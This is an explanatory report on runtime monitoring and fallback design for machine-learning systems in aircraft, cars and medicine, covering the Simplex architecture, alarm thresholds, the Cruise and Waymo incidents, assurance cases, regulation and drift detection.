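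Multiplying the new network's crash rate by the monitor's old miss rate predicts an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174. This calculation can therefore underestimate crashes. The simulated car was far less safe than any real one, so the results don't show how often or by how much this happens in practice. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

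## What should the system do when a monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm is useful only if it changes what the system does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who fainted in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and an instructor in another aircraft radioed orders to recover, but the pilot was unconscious. The aircraft survived because its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, levelled the wings and pulled up.

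A system can respond to an alarm in four main ways, and each can fail.

| Response | Example for the runway detector | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | Skip a few frames and rely on the last good position | The error outlasts the old position's accuracy |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Follow another navigation aid | The backup doesn't work in the same conditions |
| Reach a safe state | Abandon the landing and climb away | Getting there is itself dangerous |
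| Ask a person | Hand control to the pilot | The person is busy or has too little time |

Systems often use several of these responses in turn. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* suggests fallbacks for a taxiing aircraft that range from dead reckoning, which estimates the position from past speed and heading, to stopping and contacting a remote operator. The safe state depends on the vehicle, since a car can stop but an aeroplane in flight has to circle.

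### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first developed the *Simplex architecture* to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. It has three parts, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain. The advanced controller performs well but has no safety guarantee. The backup controller is simpler and safer, and may do no more than halt the vehicle. A safety monitor operates the switch between them. The cycle runs as follows:

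1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover from the vehicle's present state.
3. If it could, with some margin, the command goes through.
4. If the vehicle is about to leave the set of recoverable states, the switch connects the backup.
5. The backup stays in control until the vehicle meets a condition for switching back.

The *recovery region* is the set of states from which the backup can always recover, and its boundary determines when the system switches to the backup. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the general idea. The 777's main controller is complex, and a second one, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

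This approach is attractive for machine learning because nobody has to verify the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. With a valid proof, the backup can recover the system whatever the network did beforehand. Terrosi and colleagues did find in a driving simulation that a monitor became less effective as the network improved, but that monitor had no proven recovery region, so it could brake too late.

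The proof depends on an accurate model of the vehicle and measurement of its state. If a wet runway doubles the stopping distance, a recovery region calculated for a dry one is too large. If the monitor takes the aircraft's position from the same network it is supposed to check, a wrong position can make a dangerous state look safe.

A simple backup may also be hard to find. Braking is easy to verify, but recognising a pedestrian is not, and no simple program does it reliably. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by checking its commands during operation. In one case study, neural-network controllers prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16s despite sometimes producing unsafe commands.

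The backup must also survive whatever stopped the main controller. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of the same chip, so a software crash or cyber-attack on the neural network's side needn't disable the backup. A failure of the chip's power supply would still disable both.

### Is there enough time?

Detection, switching and recovery all have to finish before the harm occurs:

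$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{switch}}+t_{\text{recover}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car with speed $v$, braking deceleration $b$ and total delay $t$ before the brakes act, the distance to the wall must be at least

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and decelerating at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. A half-second delay before braking adds another 10 metres, so a monitor that raises the alarm only when a wall is 45 metres away is too late, even if it works perfectly from then on.

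The aircraft-taxiing project at Collins Aerospace shows how designers can create more time. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance using satellite navigation, the painted line and inertial sensors respectively. The system uses whichever monitor is currently most reliable, then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt, depending on the aircraft's position and where it is likely to come to rest.

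Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. That matters because a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard to others.

Cofer tested the arrangement with deliberately poor networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism works, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it would fail.

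The project also includes a form of OOD detection that checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It helps decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting. If it wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image, the other monitors are still running.

Some monitors are designed to wait before raising an alarm. He and colleagues studied a similar taxiing system in a flight simulator, with a monitor that updates once or ten times a second. One of their rules raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for over ten seconds. The wait avoids alarms about brief errors that the steering would correct anyway, but the aircraft drifts sideways in the meantime. The table shows the drift for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, keeps a constant 10-degree error and then brakes at 1 m/s². The speeds and the braking rate are assumptions.

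| Sideways drift | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| During the ten-second wait | 8.7 m | 17.4 m |
| During one monitor update, at one per second | 0.9 m | 1.7 m |
| While braking | 2.2 m | 8.7 m |
| Total | About 12 m | About 28 m |

On a runway 45 metres wide, the edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline. The slower aircraft stops on the runway and the faster one leaves it, although the monitor follows its rule in both cases. A developer therefore has to choose the waiting time and the maximum speed together.

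### Switching back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch. This is safe but wasteful if the problem was temporary, such as a passing shadow. If the system instead returns control as soon as the state looks safe, it may switch rapidly back and forth. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a vehicle unstable.

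Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann limit how often their taxiing system can switch controllers, and they phase in the new controller gradually to avoid a jolt.

Their system also switches to a second neural network before it falls back on the verified option. The first network performs better overall but fails when there is dirt on certain parts of the lens. The second is less accurate on clean images but less sensitive to dirt, so the system uses it when dirt appears in one of those places. This keeps the aircraft moving, but the second network is no more verified than the first, and safety depends on the monitor correctly identifying the conditions in which each one works.

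### When is rejecting an output worthwhile?

The developer has to choose the threshold at which a monitor's score triggers the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues contrast a lift with Auto GCAS. The lift should almost never miss a person standing between its doors, and false alarms matter little because people can usually take the stairs. An unnecessary manoeuvre by Auto GCAS interrupts the mission, so its false alarms have to be very rare.

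Expected loss turns this comparison into a rule. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, given the monitor's score. Let $L$ be the average loss from using a wrong output and $F$ the average loss from the fallback. If using a correct output costs nothing, the expected loss is $pL$ from using the output and $F$ from rejecting it. The system should therefore reject the output when

$$pL>F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{F}{L}.$$

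The fallback's loss has to include its own failures:

$$F=c+qH,$$

where $c$ is the routine cost, such as delay, $q$ is the probability that the fallback fails and $H$ is the loss if it does.

In this invented example, a taxiing aircraft stops whenever it rejects a position estimate. Each stop causes a delay, counted as a loss of 5 units, and in one stop in 1,000 another vehicle hits the aircraft, a loss of 5,000 units. The expected loss per stop is then $F=5+0.001\times5{,}000=10$. If using a wrong estimate leads to an average loss of 1,000 units, the aircraft should stop when the estimate has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If three stops in 1,000 lead to a collision, $F$ rises to 20 and the threshold to 2%.

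This version of the rule assumes that the fallback works equally well whether the output is right or wrong. Often it won't, because the fog that confuses the camera may also hide the runway from the pilot. If the fallback's average loss is $F_w$ when the output is wrong and $F_c$ when it is correct, the system should reject the output when

$$p(L-F_w)>(1-p)F_c.$$

If $F_w$ is as large as $L$, replacing a wrong output with the fallback gains nothing, however confident the monitor is.

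### Rare errors and frequent alarms

The probability $p$ depends on how common errors are in service as well as on the monitor. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of wrong outputs and falsely rejects 5% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 outputs:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Accepted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only $90/5{,}085=1.8\%$ of alarms are real. If one output in 100 were wrong, as might happen in a test with many difficult images, 15% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at the lower error rate, the monitor could reject at most about 0.09% of correct outputs.

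A monitor can still be worth having when so few of its alarms are real. With the invented costs above, using every output would lose $100\times1{,}000=100{,}000$ units. With the monitor, the ten misses cost 10,000 units and the 5,085 stops cost 50,850, for a total of 60,850. But if three stops in 1,000 lead to a collision, the stops cost 101,700 and the total rises to 111,700, which is worse than having no monitor. The monitor is the same in both cases, so developers need to measure the fallback's failure rate as well as the monitor's.

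A 5% loss of availability also means frequent false alarms when outputs come quickly. At ten outputs a second, 100,000 outputs take less than three hours, and a false alarm occurs every two seconds on average. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several rejections in a row before the system responds. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 8,000. Neighbouring video frames are similar, so their false alarms are not independent and the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for more rejections also uses up time needed for recovery.

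### How do people respond to false alarms?

Someone who checked all 5,085 alarms would find one real error for about every 57 alarms. Wong and colleagues found a similar burden in their sepsis study in Michigan.

The developers of Auto GCAS treated pilots' tolerance for false alarms as a design limit. In a psychological study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", a climb away from ground that posed no threat, would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people initially expect machines to be perfect and lose trust quickly when they see errors. Knowing that Auto GCAS was 98% reliable increased test pilots' trust in it.

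The requirements for Auto GCAS are, in order of priority, to do no harm, to not interfere, and to prevent collisions. The risk that pilots will turn the system off helps explain this order. An extra false alarm can do far more harm than the interruption it causes if it leads pilots to turn the system off, because the system then catches no errors.

The team therefore measured how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. The system can intervene this late only because the recovery is short, predictable and already familiar to pilots. A slower fallback would have to start earlier and so cause more unnecessary interventions.

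### A fallback that made an accident worse

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked but hit her too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that after a collision, the software would either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending partly on where the impact occurred. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over with the pedestrian underneath the car.

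*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds after the car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car in a degraded mode, which slows it to a stop |
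| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so the remote staff had no chance to intervene. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and might have continued for up to 100 feet if the pedestrian's body hadn't made a wheel slip. Cruise later reported that a mapping error also contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

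The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman objects that the term means only a stable stop, which is not necessarily the least risky outcome. The car had already stopped, and pulling over was safe only if nobody was underneath it. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, so the fallback depended on the same faulty perception that had made the situation dangerous.

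Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that a car with the updated version would have stayed still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary road testing would probably not have revealed the fault.

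Stopping suddenly has risks too. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise cars and found that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of them with injuries. That is about one crash in 760 cases, though the cases include both justified and unnecessary braking. It also reviewed incidents in which a car became immobilised, and none led to a crash or injury. The risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether others could see it. A crash count omits other harms, such as a stationary car delaying an ambulance.

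### When every car needs help at once

Asking a person works only if enough people are available. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places.

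Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Staff who can handle four times the normal demand still fall behind because the power cut is a common cause, which makes the cars need help together rather than independently.

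The same event can also weaken the connection to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. The stopped cars then blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

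Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Waymo eventually paused service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Under the threshold rule, the loss from asking for help rises with the number of cars already waiting, so a threshold that suited a small fleet may be too cautious for a large one. Fewer requests will shorten the queue but also remove a human check at junctions where the car may have misjudged the traffic.

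## How is the evidence put to a regulator and kept valid after release?

Before release, developers have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that the tests, monitors and fallback together make a system safe enough. They usually do this with an *assurance case* (also called a safety case), which consists of claims about the system, evidence for those claims, and arguments for why the evidence supports them. Each claim has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, such as "the network causes a wrong position in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches" rather than "the network is reliable".

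### A short assurance case

The table uses invented figures to outline a case for a runway detector. The size check compares the width of the runway box with the width expected at the aircraft's distance.

| Claim | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | A wrong position reaches the autopilot in at most 15 of every 100,000 approaches | All the claims below |
| Envelope | Pilots use the system only for clear daylight approaches to listed airports | Tests of the position monitor; a weather check by the pilot |
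| Testing | With ordinary images, the network causes a wrong position in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 independent test approaches without one |
| Known failures | The size check catches 90% of wrong positions | Errors from test flights and from deliberate searches |
| Unfamiliar images | These occur in at most 1 in 100 approaches and cause a wrong position in at most 1 in 10 of those; the OOD detector catches 90% of these errors | Flight records; tests with damaged lenses and new image sources |
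| Independence | The size check and the OOD detector miss errors together no more often than chance predicts | Both monitors' decisions on the same errors; a list of the parts they share |
| Fallback | After an alarm, the pilot or another navigation aid takes over in time | Simulator trials |
| Validity | The evidence still describes the software and conditions in service | Version records; monitoring after release |

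A calculation supports the top claim. Out of 100,000 approaches, 99,000 have ordinary images, and the network gives a wrong position in 99 of them. The size check misses about ten of these errors. The other 1,000 approaches have unfamiliar images, and the network gives a wrong position in 100 of them. The OOD detector misses ten of these, and the size check misses one of the ten if the two monitors miss errors independently. About 11 wrong positions therefore reach the autopilot, which is within the limit of 15.

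If a common cause makes both monitors miss the same ten errors, the total rises to about 20. The top claim is then false even though every claim about a single layer is still true, so the case needs a separate claim about independence, with its own evidence.

Writing the case out also shows how much depends on each figure. The share of approaches with unfamiliar images is partly a guess, but a reviewer can work out that the top claim would still hold if the true share were 5 in 100, provided the other claims are right. If every approach with unfamiliar images led to a wrong position, however, instead of one in ten, the total would again be about 20.

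### AMLAS and the place of OOD detection

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method for building the machine-learning part of such a case. Developers first establish what the component does in the wider system and which hazards it could contribute to. They then turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a minimum overlap between the predicted and true runway boxes. In the remaining stages, they justify the data, the training, the testing and the way they install the model in the system. Each stage comes with a template for the argument and a list of the documents needed to complete it.

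Paterson and Habli, who helped develop AMLAS, also wrote the review of OOD detection with Hodge. Hodge and colleagues find uses for OOD detection throughout development as well as in operation.

| Stage | Contribution to the safety argument |
|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate |
| Data | Evidence that the data cover the envelope and contain no stray or mislabelled examples |
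| Training and testing | Regions where the model has learned too little; a criterion for release |
| Operation | Alarms about single inputs; warnings that conditions in general have changed |

An OOD detector can therefore support claims about the data and the tests, even if it adds little as a runtime monitor. But it depends on the same data, and Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection methods in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced performance.

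The review also warns against several mistakes in using a detector to argue that a system is safe. One is to treat "in-distribution" as "safe" and report the detector's accuracy as a level of safety. Even 99% accuracy may be far too low. If a system failed on 1% of landings, an aircraft that landed four times a day would have a failure about every 25 days.

The system may handle an unfamiliar input well, but the assurance case can't show this because it assumes the system is operating in its intended conditions. Hodge and colleagues note that most research measures only how unfamiliar data affect the model. A safety argument must also cover how the model's errors affect the rest of the system, since a wrong bounding box matters only if it leads to a wrong position that a person or another system uses.

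The last difficulty is that developers may specify something other than what they intended. A detector that meets the specification will then enforce the wrong boundary. If the detector keeps learning after release, its behaviour can also drift from that of the version the assessor approved.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite *confirmation bias*, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She proposed that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

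The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recently completed safety case. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

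Defenders of safety cases reply that bias can affect any method of assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, *Assurance 2.0*, requires whoever writes the case to record in it *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false, and either answer them or openly accept them as remaining doubts. A defeater for the independence claim above might be that developers tested both monitors on images from a single simulator.

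This is a good answer if someone has the time, access and incentive to look for defeaters. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, whom the review criticised for failing to do the job properly. A developer could reduce the risk by paying a separate team to find inputs that defeat the monitors, and by reporting both what the team found and how long it searched.

### What authorities ask for

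Regulators differ in how much of this they require. The table shows the position in aviation, medicine and road vehicles in late 2026.

| Source | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation law (Part 21) | Investigating problems in service and reporting unsafe conditions | Yes |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Safety assessment and monitoring of machine learning | No, but EASA can refer to it in a particular certification project |
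| EASA's proposed AI specifications | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation | Not yet |
| US medical device reporting rules | Reporting deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Yes |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Updating AI-enabled devices after authorisation | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Not unless a law or contract requires it |

In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to identify how the machine-learning component can fail, estimate the probability of each failure conservatively, and plan for inputs outside the envelope. If a design duplicates a function to make it more reliable, developers should check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. In the runway example, this check would be evidence for the independence claim. Developers should also decide in advance which data to record in service, and set thresholds and evaluation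 periods for checking whether their design assumptions still hold.

According to the paper, EASA will initially exclude machine learning from software and hardware at the two highest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. This would probably rule out a landing system in which a single undetected error could cause a crash.

Binding rules are some way off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of the concept paper, which extends it to systems that operate with no person present.

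Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe its intended changes to a device in a plan when it first applies to sell the device. The plan also explains how the manufacturer will develop and validate each change, and assesses the likely effects. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need one.

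The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. A manufacturer can therefore leave out the plan, but it may then have to apply again each time it makes a significant change to the model. Another advantage of a plan is that the manufacturer commits to a standard for the new version before seeing the results. But if that standard is only an average, an update could pass while performing worse for a small group of patients.

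For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors and faults in AI elements that could make a vehicle behave dangerously. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it also covers the vehicle's interactions with external AI, but not the development of that AI. All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI-driven vehicles* (2025) says that the standard "mandates continuous safety monitoring during operation" and also requires field data collection and controlled updates. These requirements bind companies that claim to follow the standard, but the standard is not a law.

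### How evidence goes stale

All of these approaches call for developers to keep checking after release, because evidence can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The population may change, for example when a hospital opens a cancer ward and its sepsis model starts scoring patients with weaker immune systems. Sensors also age, and Hodge and colleagues mention camera mountings that wear and vibrate more. They also mention a car built for US roads that someone imports to the UK. A software update elsewhere can also make evidence outdated, for example if a program written for Celsius starts receiving temperatures in Fahrenheit.

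*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Either can occur without the other. If an airport repaints its terminal, the images change but the runway stays where it was, and the network may perform as well as before. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, the patients' measurements stay the same but some of the correct answers change. A monitor that examined only the inputs would raise an alarm about the harmless repainting and miss the new definition.

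A change in the mix of conditions, such as more low-sun landings in winter, can also raise the error rate without setting off an OOD detector that examines one image at a time. Developers have to compare recent images as a group with earlier ones to detect the change.

Such comparisons can be too sensitive to be useful. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of measurements by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With 100,000 images in each set, a gap of only about 0.6 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would flag a change in brightness far too small to affect the network. The assurance case depends on whether the error rate has risen, which the test does not measure.

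### A sequential test for harmful shift

If developers check the error rate every week with an ordinary statistical test that has a 5% false alarm rate, and the true rate stays exactly at the limit, they have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas designed a method for continuous checking in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They compare a lower bound on the error rate in service with an upper bound on the original rate, and calculate both so that the risk of a false alarm stays low however often developers check.

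The same idea works in a simpler form, with a score that rises after errors and falls after correct outputs:

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate, here 2%. This should allow for uncertainty in the original test.
2. Choose a higher rate that the test should detect quickly, here 4%.
3. Start the score at 1.
4. Pick an output at random and find out whether it was right. If it was wrong, multiply the score by $0.04/0.02=2$. If it was right, multiply the score by $0.96/0.98\approx0.98$.
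5. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20. Otherwise, return to step 4.

If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

$$0.02\times\frac{0.04}{0.02}+0.98\times\frac{0.96}{0.98}=1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. At lower error rates, the average multiplier is below 1. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for as long as the test runs.

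If the error rate rises to 4%, the first 100 outputs will contain about four errors and bring the score to about 2.2. After 400 outputs with 16 errors, the score is about 24 and the alarm has gone off. On average, the test needs about 380 labelled outputs to detect this change, and about ten times as many if the rate rises only to 3%.

The simple version is slow to detect deterioration in a model that has worked well for a long time. After 1,000 outputs with a 1% error rate, the score has fallen to about one millionth, and the test needs about 1,700 extra outputs to recover. Developers can restart the score every month, but the 5% limit then applies to each month separately. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the risk below 5% for the whole year. The test then needs about 690 outputs to detect a rise in the error rate to 4%.

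The test needs a label, meaning the right answer, for each output in the sample. For a runway detector, developers might work out the label after landing from an accurate record of the aircraft's position. They should use one image per approach, because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. At 20 approaches a day, collecting 380 labels takes 19 days.

A rise in the error rate takes much longer to detect when errors are rare. If the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 approaches and the true rate doubles, the test needs about 7,700 labelled approaches, which would take more than a year at the same pace. Sequential testing therefore suits errors that are fairly common and individually tolerable, but it is too slow to be the main protection against a rise in rare, catastrophic ones.

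Labels may also be misleading. If an alert leads a doctor to prescribe antibiotics early, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and a useful alert will look like a false alarm. The choice of which outputs to label can introduce another bias, because staff who check only the outputs a monitor rejected will find its false alarms but not its misses.

### Can developers estimate accuracy without labels?

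Labels are often unavailable in operation, as Naveed and colleagues note, so developers use changes in the inputs or predictions as a substitute. Other methods try to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. One, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses labelled examples from the original distribution to set a threshold on the model's confidence. The predicted accuracy is the share of new inputs with confidence above that threshold. If the model starts making wrong predictions with high confidence, ATC's estimate will be too high.

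Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Two of the datasets contain text and the rest contain images. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the models by predicted performance and by actual accuracy, then measured how well the rankings agreed:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Yu and colleagues counted a method as effective on a dataset if $\rho$ was above 0.7.

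The table shows some results for the four methods that did best overall. *Neighbourhood invariance* (NI) checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image changes slightly. *Agreement* measures how often different models give the same answer. COTT compares the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of true labels in the original data.

| Dataset | What changed | ATC | NI | Agreement | COTT |
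|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to the images | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Mostly blond men, rare in training | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays from one patient subgroup | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

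Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C, a dataset of artificially damaged images of the kind that earlier studies used most, but none was effective on all 29 datasets. Agreement was effective on the most, 20, and on three datasets no method was effective. On the chest X-rays, three of the four methods in the table tended to rank worse models above better ones.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the failures on subgroups come from misleading associations in the training data. Most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so the models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that relies on confidence then predicts high accuracy for these men. When the researchers divided another dataset into groups without such an association, the methods did not fail in this way.

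Even a high rank correlation would not be enough for monitoring a single deployed model, because a method could rank 100 models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 percentage points. Such a method would help developers choose a model, but not decide whether the current one is still safe. Developers can use these estimates to decide where to collect labels first, for example at an airport where the predicted accuracy has dropped. A high accuracy estimate at another airport is weak evidence that they don't need labels there.

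### What to recheck after retraining

Once labels confirm that accuracy has fallen, retraining may restore it, but retraining also makes some of the original evidence out of date. The table lists suggested checks for the runway system's developers to repeat after three common changes.

| Evidence | Network retrained | Camera replaced | Airport added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each condition | Retest all conditions | Retest all conditions | Test approaches to the new airport |
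| Envelope | Check that the limits still suit the network | Check image quality at the limits | Add the airport's position and elevation |
| OOD detector that uses pixels | Reset thresholds if the training images changed | Reset thresholds | Measure false alarms there |
| Monitor that uses the network's features | Rebuild and retest | Retest | Retest |
| Monitors' shared misses | Measure again | Measure again | Measure on the new images |
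| Fallback | Check how often the system will need it | Check the total delay | Check that it works there |

Developers who retrain a network to correct one fault still need to retest it under all conditions, because it may get worse elsewhere. They should compare the old and new versions on the same images and count new errors separately from corrected ones. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors on 10,000 images, and the new one corrects 60 of them but makes 30 others. The total falls to 70, but all 30 new errors could be on images of one runway.

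The test set can also become less reliable with reuse. If developers repeatedly retrain the network and keep the version that scores best on the same test images, they gradually fit the network to those images, and its score overstates its accuracy in service. They need a second test set, used only for the final decision to release a version, and they have to refresh it with new images from time to time.

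A monitor that uses the network's internal features needs the most work after retraining, because those features may have changed completely. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors that form part of the model as efficient but closely dependent on it. A check that uses only satellite navigation and the size of the runway box can stay the same, though developers still have to measure how many of the new network's errors it catches. The best OOD detector for the old network may be a poor choice for the new one.

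### How incidents change the system

Developers can use a serious error in service to find out which claim in the assurance case was false. Suppose the runway detector draws its box around a wet taxiway and the autopilot uses the position. If it was raining, the envelope claim was false, because the pilot should not have been using the system. If the sky was clear and the image looked ordinary, the network may make more errors than the tests suggested, or the size check may miss more of them. If an alarm went off but the pilot took over too late, the fallback claim was false.

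The team should then search earlier flights for the same problem. EASA asks developers to collect data on near misses as well as accidents, so they can find and correct the cause. If the search finds 12 more flights in which the box briefly jumped to a wet taxiway, the team has a failure mode to investigate instead of an isolated event. The recordings may also show how long the error lasts, which determines what kind of monitor could catch it in time.

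The remedy can involve several layers. The team can build a set of test images with varying amounts of water, sun angles and taxiway widths. Until the network does well on them, the airline can exclude wet surfaces from the envelope, including those still wet after the rain has stopped. A new monitor could compare the box with the runway's position on an airport map. If the team retrains the network on the 13 recordings, it will need other examples to test the repair.

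All of this depends on what the aircraft recorded. A log of only the images that set off an alarm contains every false alarm but none of the misses. The recorder should also save a random sample of accepted images, along with the network's output, each monitor's score and the software version. It should keep the few minutes before any manual takeover too, because a pilot may notice an error that every monitor missed.

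## Do the same layers work for language models and agents?

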